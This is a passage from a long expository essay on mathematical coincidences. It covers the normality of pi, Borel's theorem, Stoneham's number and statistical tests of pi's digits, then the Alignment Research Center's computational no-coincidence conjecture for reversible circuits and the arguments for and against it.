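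These six-digit numbers are all divisible by 37 for a common reason. The digits on three keys in a line always have the form a, a + d and a + 2d, so the number is 111,111a + 12,210d. This equals 1,221 × (91a + 10d), and 1,221 is 33 × 37.

The 13th digit of both π and e is 9, counting the digit before the decimal point. Nobody knows of a common reason for this, and a match with a 1 in 10 chance doesn't need one. On Lange's definition, the match is a coincidence only if it has no common explanation, and failing to find one doesn't establish that. Probability is more useful here because we can calculate how surprising the match is before we know whether a reason exists.

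A fairer test would be for mathematicians to list regularities as they find them, record how surprising each one is, and see how many have reasons after 10 or 20 years. The closest existing example is probably the busy beaver search, which covered every machine on its list, interesting or not, but very few of those machines did anything surprising. Christiano and colleagues, like Wolfram, think that mathematicians systematically avoid areas without the kind of structure that makes proofs possible. Number theory has flourished for thousands of years because people kept finding things to say about the primes, whereas systems like the Collatz problem never acquired a comparable field. If there are outrageous coincidences without reasons, they are more likely to be among such systems, where few people have looked.

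## The digits of pi and surprises of probability zero

A finite surprise, however large, could always be bad luck. Claim 3 is that a fact luck cannot account for at all would have a finite explanation. The commenter's example was the possibility that pi is not normal.

### How the surprise grows

Suppose that 11% of the first N digits of pi were 3s. We could calculate the chance that N random digits would include at least that many 3s.

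| Digits examined | Number of 3s | Standard deviations above the mean | Surprise in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 110 | 1.05 | 2.7 |
| 100,000 | 11,000 | 10.5 | 83 |
| 1,000,000 | 110,000 | 33 | 785 |

In 1,000 digits, an excess this large is ordinary. A given digit would show it about one time in six, and any of the ten digits could. If the same proportional excess continued as N grew, every 1,284 digits would add about one bit of surprise. Over 314 trillion digits, the most anyone has computed, the surprise would reach about 245 billion bits. The statement would hardly get longer, because N can be written in fewer than 50 bits.

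So if the bias lasts forever, its surprise grows without limit. But if the excess is confined to the first million digits, its surprise stays at 785 bits however many digits follow. Pi could contain such an excess and still be normal, because later digits soon make it negligible in the overall count. Among the first trillion digits, 10,000 extra 3s would amount to only 0.03 standard deviations.

A normal number must contain far stranger stretches, such as a million 3s in a row. At any particular place, such a run has about 3.3 million bits of surprise. But in random digits we should expect the first one at roughly the 10^1,000,000th digit, and writing down a position that far out takes about 3.3 million bits. The length of the statement accounts for all of the surprise, as Hilton's rule requires.

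### Borel's theorem

In 1909, Émile Borel proved that almost every real number is normal in every base. "Almost every" means that if you pick a number between 0 and 1 by choosing its digits at random, it is normal with probability one.

The proof uses the same calculation as the table. For random digits, the chance that at least 11% of the first N are 3s is no more than 2^(−0.00078N). Adding up these upper limits for N = 1, 2, 3 and so on gives about 1,850, so on average the share of 3s is 11% or more at no more than about 1,850 values of N. Since this average is finite, the chance of infinitely many such values is zero, and with probability one the share stays below 11% from some point on. The same reasoning works for 10.1%, 10.01% and so on, for shares that are too low, and, with a little more care, for all other blocks of digits in every base.

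This leaves an endless list of ways in which a number could fail to be normal, each with probability zero. The list is countable, meaning that we can number its entries 1, 2, 3 and so on. Because each failure has probability zero, the first is less likely than half of one in a billion, the second less likely than a quarter of it, the third less likely than an eighth, and so on. These bounds add up to one in a billion, so the chance that at least one failure happens is no greater than that. The same argument works for any other positive probability, however small, so the chance must be zero.

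Every fraction is an exception, because its digits eventually repeat. So is every number without a 7 in its decimal digits, and there are more of those than even an infinite list could hold. *Normal and pseudonormal numbers* (2021) cites Greg Martin's 2001 proof that there is an irrational number whose digits are unevenly distributed in every base. But a number chosen at random has probability zero of being one of these exceptions.

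Under Hilton's rule, therefore, no statement is long enough to make an accidental failure of normality likely, because when the default estimate is zero, the expected number of statements that are true by chance is zero at any length.

### Every definable constant at once

Mathematicians care about many constants besides pi, and they could define infinitely many more. The addition argument rules out even a few of them failing to be normal by accident.

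Every definition in a fixed formal language is a finite text, so we can list them all by length, and alphabetically within each length. The constants they define are therefore countable. If each constant has zero probability of failing to be normal, the probability that at least one of them fails is also zero. This holds even if the constants aren't independent, as with π and π + 1, which have the same digits after the decimal point.

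The argument requires both that the surprise be infinite and that the list be countable. If the surprise were finite, say 20 bits for each constant, we should expect infinitely many accidents in an infinite list. And the argument does not work for all real numbers, because they are not countable. A random choice always lands on some real number, even though it had zero chance of landing on that one.

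The argument applies only to definable constants whose definitions have no connection with the frequencies of their digits. It does not apply to 1/3, for example, which is definable but whose digits are all 3s. Among the constants it does apply to, we should expect no exceptions.

### What an exception would need

Let q be the chance that some structure in pi makes its digits fail to be normal. The chance that pi is not normal is then q plus (1 − q) times zero, which is q. Borel's theorem therefore implies that a bias would be due to structure, but it doesn't show how likely that structure is or that anyone could describe it in a finite number of words.

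Claim 2 would not supply this either. Suppose that 11% of all the digits of pi were 3s, and that for every large N there was a compact explanation of the excess in the first N digits. Checking the excess directly takes at least N steps, so an explanation with √N symbols would count as compact. But such explanations could keep getting longer as N grew, and none of them would have to explain the whole bias. If their lengths stayed below some limit, one explanation would have to work for infinitely many values of N, because there are only finitely many texts below any given length. Claim 3 therefore also needs to assume that there is such a limit. That is plausible for a number with such a short definition, but nobody has shown it.

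The idea that pi's digits behave like random ones is an assumption, and in one respect it is false. A short program can print the digits of pi, but there are only countably many programs, so the chance that an infinite sequence of random digits would match the output of any of them is zero. Under the random model, it is therefore infinitely surprising that pi can be computed, yet the program is a finite explanation. This supports claim 3, though it is an easy case.

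People who use the random model assume that it is right about frequencies even though it is wrong about this. Roba and Podnieks (2025), in *Digits of pi*, suggest that the assumption may rest on a vague intuition that the definitions of natural constants are "orthogonal" to the principles of decimal expansion. That seems a fair description, since pi is defined by circles and we use ten digits because we have ten fingers.

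### What mathematicians have proved about pi

Johann Lambert proved in the 1760s that pi is irrational, so its digits never settle into a repeating cycle, and at least two different digits must appear infinitely often. Nobody has proved that a third does, so mathematicians cannot rule out that the expansion eventually contains only 0s and 1s. A bound that Doron Zeilberger and Wadim Zudilin proved in 2020 implies that, for large enough n, a run of 0s that starts right after the nth digit must end before about the 7.11n-th. Runs of 0s in random digits would be far shorter than this bound allows. Nobody has proved that pi or √2 is normal in any base.

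The most promising approach to pi comes from a formula that David Bailey, Peter Borwein and Simon Plouffe found with a computer program in the mid-1990s. Pi is the sum, over k = 0, 1, 2, …, of

(1/16^k) × (4/(8k+1) − 2/(8k+4) − 1/(8k+5) − 1/(8k+6)).

The formula contains powers of 16, so it suits base 16, in which pi begins 3.243F (F stands for 15). Multiplying by 16^n moves the first n digits in front of the point, where they can be ignored. Each of the early terms then requires only the remainder when a power of 16 is divided by a fairly small number, which repeated squaring finds quickly. A computer can therefore find digits far along the expansion without computing the earlier ones. People who compute record numbers of digits use this as a check. According to Numberworld's *Records Set by y-cruncher*, the run that reached 300 trillion digits in April 2025 took 225 days, and checking its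 last digits with the formula took about six hours.

The formula also turns the normality of pi into a question about a simple process. Start with x = 0. At step n, multiply x by 16, add

(120n² − 89n + 16)/(512n⁴ − 1024n³ + 712n² − 206n + 21),

and drop the whole-number part. The first four values are about 0.133, 0.263, 0.246 and 0.963. Multiplying these by 16 and rounding down gives 2, 4, 3 and 15, the first four base-16 digits of pi after the point. The added fraction shrinks roughly as 0.23/n², so the process comes closer and closer to just shifting the digits of pi one place at a time. If its values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in the long run, pi is normal in base 16. It is then also normal in base 2, since each base-16 digit stands for four binary ones.

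Bailey and Richard Crandall conjectured, in what they called Hypothesis A, that every process of this general type either spreads out evenly or settles down to finitely many values. Berkeley Lab (2001), Bailey's employer, reported his view that proving even one particular case could have remarkable consequences. The process for the natural logarithm of 2 looks almost trivial, but nobody can prove that it spreads out evenly either. Each step doubles x, adds 1/n, and drops the whole-number part.

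Gowers remarks that, strangely, the formula might offer more hope of proving that pi is not normal in base 16 than of finding a bias in base 10. But the probable answer to the question about the process would imply that pi is normal in base 16. That would not show that pi is normal in base 10, because a number can be normal in one base and not in another.

### Normal in base 2 but not in base 6

The standard example is a number that Richard Stoneham studied in 1973. It is the sum, over n = 1, 2, 3, …, of 1/(3^n · 2^(3^n)), which begins

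1/(3 · 2^3) + 1/(9 · 2^9) + 1/(27 · 2^27) + …

Stoneham proved that this number is normal in base 2. *An arithmetical excursion via Stoneham numbers* (Coons, 2012) describes its digits as the repeating blocks of certain fractions, joined end to end. From just after binary digit 3^m up to digit 3^(m+1), the expansion follows that of a fraction with denominator 3^m. The fraction's digits repeat every 2·3^(m−1) places, so this stretch contains exactly three copies of the repeating block. Within each copy, the remainders in the long division run through every number below 3^m that is not a multiple of 3. These remainders are spread almost evenly, so every short block of binary digits appears about as often as normality requires.

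The same number is not normal in base 6, and *A Non-Normality Result* (Bailey, 2007) gives a short proof. Since 6 is 2 × 3, the sum of the first m terms has a base-6 expansion that stops by the 3^m-th digit. The next term is so small that its first non-zero digit comes at about digit 1.16 × 3^m, and all the digits in between are 0. With m = 6, for example, the 121 digits from the 730th to the 850th are all 0s. If the base-6 digits were random, a run of 0s that long at a given place would carry 313 bits of surprise.

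These gaps grow in proportion to the length of the expansion, so their effect on the share of 0s never fades. If 0s made up one-sixth of the first 3^m digits, they would make up 28% of the digits by the end of the next gap. So the share can never settle at one-sixth. By default this is infinitely surprising, yet it has an explanation that takes only a paragraph.

In *Nonnormality of Stoneham constants* (2012), Bailey and Jonathan Borwein (Peter's brother) extended the result to many other bases and to a family of similar numbers. MathWorld lists a proof from September 2026 that answers one of their questions about the normality of sums of two such numbers. The AI model ChatGPT-6 Astra reportedly found the proof and wrote a computer-checkable version, but by 13 September nobody had reported an independent review by a specialist.

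Stoneham's number supports claim 3, but mathematicians could analyse its digits because of its special form. The same is true of most numbers that anyone has proved normal. A simpler example is 0.123456789101112…, which D. G. Champernowne proved normal in base 10 in 1933. Chaitin's Ω is a rare exception. Chaitin defined it for another purpose, but it is normal in every base, as he points out in *Meta Math! The Quest for Omega*.

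### Patterns that begin late

Gowers's argument that pi is normal has two steps: any bias would need a reason, and almost any reason he can imagine would make the bias obvious within the first million digits. Borel's theorem supports the first step to the extent that it rules out a bias arising by accident. The second step is an estimate of q, and Gowers considers it slightly less convincing.

Gowers worries that some patterns with natural explanations mislead anyone who checks only small cases, as the run of nines in e^(π√163) does. But that pattern is present from the start and ends late, whereas pi has passed so many tests that a pattern making it non-normal would have to begin late. For example, if pi contained only finitely many 7s, the last one would have to lie beyond every digit computed so far. Gowers finds it very hard to imagine how anyone could prove that a bias appears only after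 trillions of digits.

When he wrote, the record was 62.8 trillion digits. The technology publication StorageReview set the current record of 314 trillion at the end of 2025, and Guinness World Records recognises it in *Pi-high computing achievement* (2026).

Stoneham's number behaves as the second step predicts. Its base-6 expansion has a run of sixteen 0s before the 100th digit, so someone reading the digits would become suspicious long before the millionth.

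Patterns that begin late are easy to contrive. One could define a number that matches pi for the first 10^100 digits and has only 0s after that. The reason for the pattern is then visible in the definition, which has to include 10^100 or something like it. Such a number is unnatural by Gowers's criterion.

Skelet #1, a five-state Turing machine that starts to repeat itself only after about 5.42 × 10^51 steps, is a harder case for Gowers. Its table of instructions contains no large number, so a short definition can produce regularity that begins extremely late. But Skelet #1 was one of the 13 machines that were hardest to analyse on a list of 181 million, which suggests that such behaviour is rare even among small programs. Nothing in the known formulas for pi resembles the counter that causes the delay. Gowers's second step therefore still holds, but as a judgment that such behaviour is rare.

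### Testing the digits

The most direct test of normality is to count blocks of digits. Trueb (2016), in *Digit Statistics of the First π^e Trillion Decimal Digits of π*, counted every block of one, two or three digits in the first 22.46 trillion decimal digits and the first 18.65 trillion base-16 digits. All 5,478 block frequencies were within four standard deviations of the values expected for random digits, which would happen by chance about 70% of the time.

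Roba and Podnieks point out that the ten decimal digits' frequencies varied about 25% more than expected, and ask whether this should count as confirmation. It should, because the expected variation is very uncertain with only ten frequencies to compare. Trueb calculates that the discrepancy is only half a standard deviation.

Razeto and Rossi (2026), in *Can π generate itself?*, used all 314 trillion digits. They cut the digits into groups and read each group as the two coordinates of a point in a square. If the points are evenly spread, the share that falls inside a quarter circle should be π/4. Of 22,428,557,114,832 points, 17,615,350,257,158 fell inside. This gives an estimate for pi of 3.14159313, with a standard error of 0.00000035. The estimate is about 1.4 standard errors too high. An estimate from random digits would be off by at least that much 17% of the time.

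The true fit is probably even closer, because cutting coordinates off after seven digits makes them slightly too small, which by itself should raise the estimate by about 0.0000004. The paper gives the length of each coordinate as seven digits in one place and eight in another, but the number of points is consistent with seven.

A single estimate could miss many kinds of bias, since an excess in one part of the square could cancel a shortage in another. In a more thorough test in the same paper, Razeto and Rossi counted how often each of the 10 million possible seven-digit numbers came up in each of the 628 files that hold the digits. The 628 resulting p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be if the digits behave randomly.

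Roba and Podnieks present their own tests as evidence against the random model. They kept a running total of the first billion digits of each of twelve constants (ten billion for pi) and compared it with its expected value, which is 4.5 times the number of digits added. For seven of the constants, including pi, the total stayed mostly on one side of the expected value. Two theorems about sums of random digits say that the totals should follow a bell curve and, in the long run, swing back and forth within known limits. Roba and Podnieks looked for both patterns and found no evidence of either.

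But random digits behave this way too. About 41% of long random walks spend at least 90% of their time on one side of their starting point, so we should expect about five constants out of twelve to do so. The running totals are also far from independent evidence, because the totals after nine billion and ten billion digits add up mostly the same digits. A graph of all the totals therefore need not look like a bell curve. The theorem about swings is almost useless at this scale, because one of the factors in its limits grows only from 2.41 to 2.50 between 100 million and 10 billion digits.

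Passing such tests is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because a test that fails to find a bias does not measure the evidence against one. *Bayesian Evidence Accumulation in Experimental Mathematics* (2016) proposes comparing how well two hypotheses predict the counts. One is that all ten digits are equally common, and the other is that their frequencies may differ. If the second hypothesis treats every possible set of ten frequencies as equally likely, Trueb's counts favour equal frequencies by more than 10^50 to 1.

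Those odds are enormous because the alternative is a poor one, since most sets of ten frequencies are nowhere near equal and a few thousand digits are enough to rule them out. The counts provide hardly any evidence against a faint bias. In 314 trillion digits, a digit that made up 10.00001% of the expansion would exceed its expected count by about six standard deviations, but an excess from one that made up 10.000001% would be too small to distinguish from chance variation. The fainter bias would still be infinitely surprising if it lasted forever, though its surprise would grow by only one bit every 1.25 quadrillion digits.

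In *An Empirical Approach to the Normality of π*, Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2012) tried to draw a conclusion about the whole expansion from tests of about four trillion base-16 digits. They used a model in which blocks of digits occur like random events. Under this model, it is extraordinarily unlikely, given the tested digits, that pi is not normal in base 16. But the model is another version of the assumption in question, so the result should not persuade someone who doubts that the later digits are random.

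### "I don't know"

The sceptic who commented on the Alignment Research Center post believed that pi is normal, but meant the answer "I don't know" as a challenge to people who want to replace mathematical taste with a rule.

"I don't know" is a correct report of what has been proved about whether pi is normal, and Gowers acknowledges that normality may even be unprovable. But a person who gives that answer must still decide how to bet, and offering even odds would be foolish. The countable argument rules out an accidental failure of normality, the tests rule out any strong bias that begins early in the digits, and the familiar formulas for pi suggest no reason for a bias in base 10.

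The digits of pi could still have a structure that is very faint or begins very late. No rule yet gives a probability for this, so the sceptic is right that confidence that there is no such structure depends partly on experience with other constants. Computing more digits will help only slowly in detecting a faint bias. The tests so far have not changed the odds between no bias and a bias that begins after the quadrillionth digit, because both predict the same results for the digits tested.

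## The claim made precise for reversible circuits

Circuits are a better subject than pi for a general statement about coincidences because they come in unlimited supply, whereas nobody can draw more numbers like pi to see how often they have unexplained biases. In 2023 ARC used circuits to formulate a version of the no-coincidence principle that mathematicians could in principle prove or refute, which Neyman's post presents as the computational no-coincidence conjecture. The conjecture replaces the vague parts of claim 2 with a particular surprising property, a limit on the length of an explanation, and a limit on how many circuits may wrongly seem to have one.

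### Circuits that lose no information

A circuit carries bits along parallel wires and changes them with gates. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. The other three possible inputs all give 0, so an output of 0 doesn't determine the input. In a reversible circuit, every gate sends different inputs to different outputs. A NOT gate does this by swapping 0 and 1. So does the Toffoli gate, which acts on three wires and flips the third bit if the first two are both 1. Applying it twice restores the original bits. Because every gate is reversible, the whole circuit permutes the set of possible bit strings.

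The conjecture is about reversible circuits with 3n wires. A circuit has property P if no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros. When n = 1, the circuit has three wires, and P requires all four inputs that end in 0 to give outputs that end in 1. Of the 40,320 ways to rearrange the eight strings of three bits, 576 do this, or 1 in 70.

Some circuits have P for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that negates every bit turns an input ending in n zeros into an output ending in n ones.

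### The verifier and the advice string

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most some fixed power of its input's length, such as the square or the cube. Checking P by brute force takes much longer for most circuits of interest, because 2^(2n) inputs end in n zeros, or about 10^60 inputs when n = 100.

The conjecture is that a faster kind of check exists. A verifier is an algorithm that receives a circuit and an advice string, and either accepts or rejects. According to the Alignment Research Center, there is a polynomial-time verifier that meets two conditions:

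1. For every circuit with P, some advice string makes the verifier accept, and the string's length is at most a fixed power of the circuit's size.
2. For 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice string makes the verifier accept.

ARC suspects that the advice never needs to be much longer than a description of the circuit itself.

The post suggests defining a random circuit as one with n² layers. Each layer divides the 3n wires into groups of three at random and puts one of the 40,320 possible gates on each group. ARC doubts that the details matter much as long as the circuits are deep enough to mix their inputs well. But the choice of gates can matter, because a circuit made only of Toffoli gates always sends all zeros to all zeros and so never has P. With only those gates, the conjecture would be trivially true, since a verifier could reject everything.

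For a simple example of useful advice, suppose that every gate touching a particular one of the last n wires either always flips that wire's bit or always leaves it unchanged, and that an odd number of these gates flip it. A 0 entering on this wire then always comes out as a 1, so the circuit has P. The advice string only has to identify the wire. The verifier goes through the gates on it, counts those that flip its bit, and accepts if the number is odd.

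This verifier never accepts a circuit that lacks P, but it misses circuits that have P for any other reason. The conjecture requires a single verifier that can handle every possible reason.

### How unlikely the property is

To get a default estimate for P, treat the circuit as a random rearrangement of all the strings of 3n bits. Each of the 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros then has a 1 in 2^n chance of giving an output that ends in n zeros, so we should expect 2^n of them to do so. If the outputs are roughly independent, the chance that none does is

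(1 − 2^(−n))^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n).

For n = 10 this probability is e^(−1,024), or about 1,477 bits of surprise. Each increase of 1 in n doubles the surprise, while the length of the circuit's description grows much more slowly. The table compares the surprise with the description length for circuits with 100 gates, each placed on any three wires, and for ARC's random circuits.

| Circuits | Bits needed to pick one out | Surprise of P in bits |
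|---|---|---|
| 100 gates, n = 10 | 2,730 | 1,477 |
| 100 gates, n = 12 | 2,810 | 5,909 |
| ARC's circuits, n = 10 (1,000 gates) | 21,300 | 1,477 |
| ARC's circuits, n = 16 (4,096 gates) | 92,700 | 94,500 |

By Hilton's rule, we should expect about 2^1,250 of the 100-gate circuits with n = 10 to have P by luck. With n = 12, the expected number is about 2^(−3,100), so we should expect none. For ARC's circuits, the surprise first exceeds the length at n = 16, and the gap then widens so fast that even infinitely many larger circuits are very unlikely to include one that has P by luck. Under this model, the probability of having P by luck falls faster than the number of circuits grows, so the universe would not eventually get lucky given enough chances, as one reader of the post thought it would.

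The conjecture is also consistent with the existence of circuits that have P for no reason. Such circuits are likely to exist only when their descriptions take more than about 1.44 × 2^n bits. The number of inputs to try, 2^(2n), is then less than the square of the description's length, so a polynomial-time verifier can check P by trying them all.

### Structure against luck

The model fails for some circuits. If it were right about every circuit, we should expect no circuit with n = 16 to have P, but the circuit that negates every bit has it. ARC notes that the true share of circuits with P must therefore be far higher than e^(−2^n).

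We can see how much higher by counting circuits with a flipped wire of the kind described above. Of the 100-gate circuits with n = 10, about 1 in 20,000 have P for this reason alone, because a circuit with so few gates can leave some wires almost untouched. So even where chance should produce a very large number of circuits with P, those that have P because of their structure outnumber them by more than 2^1,400 to one.

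Such a wire is much rarer in ARC's deeper circuits, because each wire passes through a gate in every layer. Only one gate in 35 either always preserves or always flips a given bit. At n = 16 there are 256 layers, and the chance that any of the last 16 wires meets only such gates and is flipped an odd number of times is about 2^(−1,310). The chance that P holds by luck is far smaller, about 2^(−94,500).

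The conjecture still depends on P being rare among random circuits. Hilton wrote that if more than a tiny share of random circuits had P, it would no longer be an outrageous coincidence and ARC would have to abandon the conjecture. Computer scientists conjecture that deep random reversible circuits are pseudorandom, meaning that no fast test can tell them from random rearrangements. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) also cites a proof by Gay and colleagues that the outputs of such circuits are nearly independent.

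Near-independence between pairs of outputs is enough to make P small. The expected number of outputs that end in n zeros is 2^n, with a standard deviation of about √(2^n). A count of zero would be about √(2^n) standard deviations below the mean, and Chebyshev's inequality limits the probability of this to about 1 in 2^n. This bound is much weaker than e^(−2^n), but it keeps P well below 1% once n is larger than about 7.

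### Two versions that failed

ARC's first attempt used ordinary circuits with n input bits and one output bit. The surprising property was that the circuit outputs 1 for every input. If the outputs were coin tosses, this would have 2^n bits of surprise.

But random ordinary circuits do not behave like coin tosses. Gates such as AND can map two different inputs to the same values in some layer, and every later layer is then the same for both. In a deep enough circuit, nearly all inputs merge this way, so the supposed coincidence is common, and many random circuits always output 0 or always output 1.

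This version also had a flaw that better-behaved circuits would not have fixed. A verifier could ignore the advice, try the circuit on a few random inputs, and accept if it output 1 every time. A circuit that outputs 1 on half of its inputs has less than a one in a million chance of passing 20 trials. The verifier would satisfy the conjecture without any explanation of why a circuit always outputs 1.

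ARC then tried circuits with 2n input bits and n output bits, and the property that the output is never all zeros. Sampling no longer works, because in a typical circuit only about one input in 2^n gives all zeros. For n = 100, a verifier would have to try about 10^30 inputs to expect to find one. However, these circuits still sent different inputs to the same output. Reversible circuits also solve this problem, since they never do that, and P is hard to test by sampling for the same reason. ARC acknowledges that a cleverer sampling method might make this version trivial too, in which case it would revise the conjecture again.

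### Why 99% cannot become 100%

If the verifier had to reject every circuit without P, instead of 99% of random ones, the conjecture would settle one of the main open questions in the theory of computation.

A property is in the class NP if every object that has it has a short certificate of this that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. It is in coNP if every object that lacks it has such a certificate of lacking it. Circuit equivalence is in coNP because a single input on which two circuits give different outputs shows that they are not equivalent, but no equally short certificate is known for showing that two circuits always agree. *Strong equivalence of reversible circuits is coNP-complete* (2013) proves that testing equivalence is as hard as any problem in coNP even when the circuits are reversible.

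Property P has the same asymmetry. You can show that a circuit lacks P by finding one input that ends in n zeros and whose output also ends in n zeros, but to show that a circuit has P, you have to show that no such input exists.

ARC shows that P is as hard as any problem in coNP by converting ordinary circuits into reversible ones. Take any ordinary circuit with n input bits and one output bit. Build a reversible circuit whose 3n input bits form three blocks, x, y and z. If the ordinary circuit outputs 1 for x, the new circuit changes nothing. If it outputs 0, the new circuit flips every bit of z. An input in which z is all zeros therefore gives an output that ends in n zeros exactly when the ordinary circuit outputs 1 for x. So the new circuit has P exactly when the ordinary circuit never outputs 1. (ARC's footnote has this the wrong way round.)

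A verifier that made no mistakes would thus provide short certificates for every problem in coNP, so NP and coNP would be equal. Most complexity theorists, and ARC, believe they are different. Conversely, if NP and coNP were equal, some verifier would accept exactly the circuits with P, and the conjecture would be true. This is why ARC describes the conjecture as a much weaker version of NP = coNP.

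The weakening matters because nearly all random objects look random in ways that are easy to test. For example, in a long string of random bits, the share of zeros is almost certainly between 49.9% and 50.1%. A verifier that is allowed to be wrong about 1% of circuits can rely on such tests. It could first count how often each type of gate appears and accept any circuit with unusual proportions, since it might have some structure that leads to P.

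ARC chose 99% mainly for convenience. It suspects that a verifier could reject all but an exponentially small share of random circuits, though a stricter verifier might need longer advice or more time.

### Accepting circuits that lack the property

A good verifier will have to accept some circuits that lack P. ARC's example is a circuit that leaves the first n wires unchanged and rearranges the strings on the other 2n wires with no discernible pattern. For inputs that end in n zeros, only the middle n bits affect the last n outputs. That leaves 2^n cases, each with a 1 in 2^n chance of giving an output that ends in n zeros, so the chance that none does is about 1/e, or 37%.

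Knowing that the circuit leaves n wires alone therefore reduces the surprise of P from about 1.44 × 2^n bits to about 1.44 bits. The rest is luck, and there may be no further reason for it. The verifier must accept the 37% of these circuits that have P, and it may be unable to tell them from the other 63%, so it should accept every circuit that leaves n wires alone. Few random circuits do, so accepting them all hardly affects the second condition. The advice string is a reason in the sense that it makes P unsurprising, but it doesn't prove that the circuit has P.

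The same leniency answers an obvious objection to the conjecture. A random logical formula might have 100 variables and 1,000 clauses, each ruling out one combination of values for three variables. The expected number of solutions is about 10^(−28), so the formula almost certainly has none. Standard proof methods usually need exponentially long arguments to show that large formulas of this kind have no solution. If we turn such a formula into an ordinary circuit that outputs 1 only for solutions, ARC's construction gives a reversible circuit that has P, but there may be no short proof that it does.

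The verifier can still accept this circuit because its construction is visible. The first 2n wires emerge unchanged, which would be extremely unlikely in a random circuit. For the same reason, the verifier would also accept circuits built from formulas that do have solutions, and it is allowed to because such circuits are so rare.

A mixture of random formulas in which, say, only one in 1,000 has no solution would not refute the general principle either. Having no solution would then carry only 10 bits of surprise, while picking out a formula takes thousands of bits, so Hilton's rule gives no reason to expect an explanation. A counterexample must concern a property so unlikely that luck could not account for even one case.

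### Succeeding without a reason

Because the verifier is allowed to make mistakes, it might satisfy both conditions without identifying anything we would call a reason for P.

Suppose the advice string is a fast program that prints a description of the circuit and is more than 7 bits shorter than that description. By the counting theorem for compression, fewer than one circuit in 128 has a program that short, so a verifier that accepts only such programs would meet the second condition. It would also meet the first condition if every circuit with P had such a program. The advice would then show that the circuit is atypical, but it might be unrelated to zeros at the ends of strings.

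For large n, every circuit with P has a short program. Because P is rare, the program can identify the circuit by its place in a list of all circuits with P. But such a program would have to search through an enormous number of circuits, and the verifier has only polynomial time. It is unknown whether every circuit with P also has a short program that is fast.

ARC acknowledges that its conjecture is weaker in this respect than its actual belief that a circuit's structure explains the circuit's surprising properties. It thinks the conjecture is more likely to be true for an unsatisfying reason than to be false for an unsatisfying reason.

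### Counting triangles

Before it turned to circuits, ARC considered a simpler setting in which the no-coincidence principle is provable, which Hilton described in a comment on the post. There are three groups of n points, and each pair of points from different groups is joined with probability about 1/√n. A triangle is three points, one from each group, that are all joined to each other.

With n = 10,000, each possible link has a probability of 1/100, which gives about 3 million links and one million triangles. The standard deviation of the number of triangles is about 2,000. In general, the expected number of triangles is about n^1.5 and the standard deviation is proportional to n^0.75. Hilton treats the number of triangles as an outrageous coincidence if it is at least about n^(1.75+ε), for any fixed ε > 0. The excess is then about n^(1+ε) standard deviations. If the number of triangles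 followed a bell curve, the surprise would grow as n^(2+2ε) bits, which eventually exceeds the 3n² bits needed to specify which links are present.

The proposition is that some verifier accepts every sufficiently large network with that many triangles, given the right advice, but has almost no chance of accepting a random one, whatever the advice. The verifier must run in linear time, which means it can take at most a fixed multiple of the number of links in steps. It could count the triangles if it were allowed polynomial time.

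We can prove this by looking at individual points. If a network with n = 10,000 has 10 million triangles, the 10,000 points in the first group belong to 1,000 triangles each on average, so at least one of them belongs to 1,000 or more. In a random network, a point belongs to about 100 triangles, and it is overwhelmingly likely that no point belongs to close to 1,000. The advice is the label of a point that belongs to at least 1,000 triangles. The verifier marks the points joined to it, then goes through the list of links once and counts those that join two marked points, since each of these completes a triangle with the labeled point.

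Structure can also produce a high triangle count with far less surprise than luck can. Ten million triangles would be about 4,500 standard deviations above the mean, which is nearly 15 million bits of surprise on a bell curve. But if someone picks 215 points in each group and links every pair from different groups, those points alone form about 9.9 million triangles. These links have a combined surprise of less than a million bits.

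Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt generalised the result from triangles to polygons with more sides, and to the permanent, a quantity calculated from a grid of numbers. ARC concluded that none of these settings was rich enough to make the principle interesting, even though computing permanents exactly is extremely hard. In the triangle case, the total is a sum over points, so any large excess must show up at an individual point. Nothing similar is known for P, because the reason that no output ends in n zeros could be spread over the whole circuit.

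### Experiments with small circuits

A reader of the post asked why we should expect a short heuristic argument for a circuit picked at random from all those with P. ARC replied that it had run some experiments with small reversible circuits. Each circuit it generated this way had a very obvious structure that made it immediately clear why the circuit had P.

ARC did not give the sizes of the circuits or say how many it generated, and it acknowledged that the experiments do not settle what happens as circuits grow. It bases its expectations for large circuits mostly on the same intuition as Gowers.

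Choosing circuits at random also limits what the experiments can show. The count for 100-gate circuits suggests that a random circuit with P will usually have one of the simplest and most common structures, such as a flipped wire. But the first condition applies to every circuit with P, including those with structures so rare that random selection would never find them. The experiments therefore support the idea that circuits have P for a reason much more often than by luck, but they are weak evidence that a single verifier could recognise all the reasons.

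### Doubts about the conjecture

ARC reports that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. But both sides have struggled to find strong evidence, and there are reasons to expect this to continue.

ARC thinks that the conjecture, if true, is probably independent of the standard axioms of set theory, so it could not be proved from them. A proof would have to rule out that some circuits have P by luck, however implausible this is, and ARC expects that nobody can do so. The conjecture would then be probvious in Conway's sense. ARC still considers it realistic to find a particular verifier that probably works, even if no one could ever prove it.

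A refutation would be difficult too. It would need an infinite family of circuits, because the limit on the advice string's length allows any constant factor, so no single circuit can be a counterexample. One commenter argued that nobody could prove such a family to be a counterexample, because the proof that all its members have P could itself serve as the advice. ARC found the point interesting but replied that it applies only to constructive proofs. Someone might show that every verifier misses some circuit with P without being able to say which one.

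The conjecture is also hard to refute because it would be true if NP and coNP were equal, as De Bona (2025) points out in *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*. A refutation would prove that NP and coNP differ, and hence that some problems in NP cannot be solved in polynomial time. Whether such problems exist is the most famous open question in computer science, so the lack of a refutation is poor evidence for the conjecture.

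### Amplifying the 99%

De Bona asked whether a verifier that is correct on 99% of circuits could be used to build one that makes fewer mistakes. The new verifier would run the original twice, once on the circuit and once on a translated version.

Suppose a verifier wrongly accepts 1% of the random circuits without P. Each of these mistakes has a short certificate, made up of the advice that made the verifier accept and an input showing that the circuit lacks P. Recognising such mistakes is therefore a problem in NP. Finding out whether a circuit lacks P is as hard as any problem in NP, so there is a fast translation that turns each circuit C into a circuit f(C) that lacks P exactly when C is one of the mistakes.

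The new verifier accepts C only if the old one accepts both C and f(C), with suitable advice for each. If C has P, it is not a mistake, so f(C) has P too and the new verifier accepts C. If C is a mistake, f(C) lacks P, so the old verifier might reject f(C).

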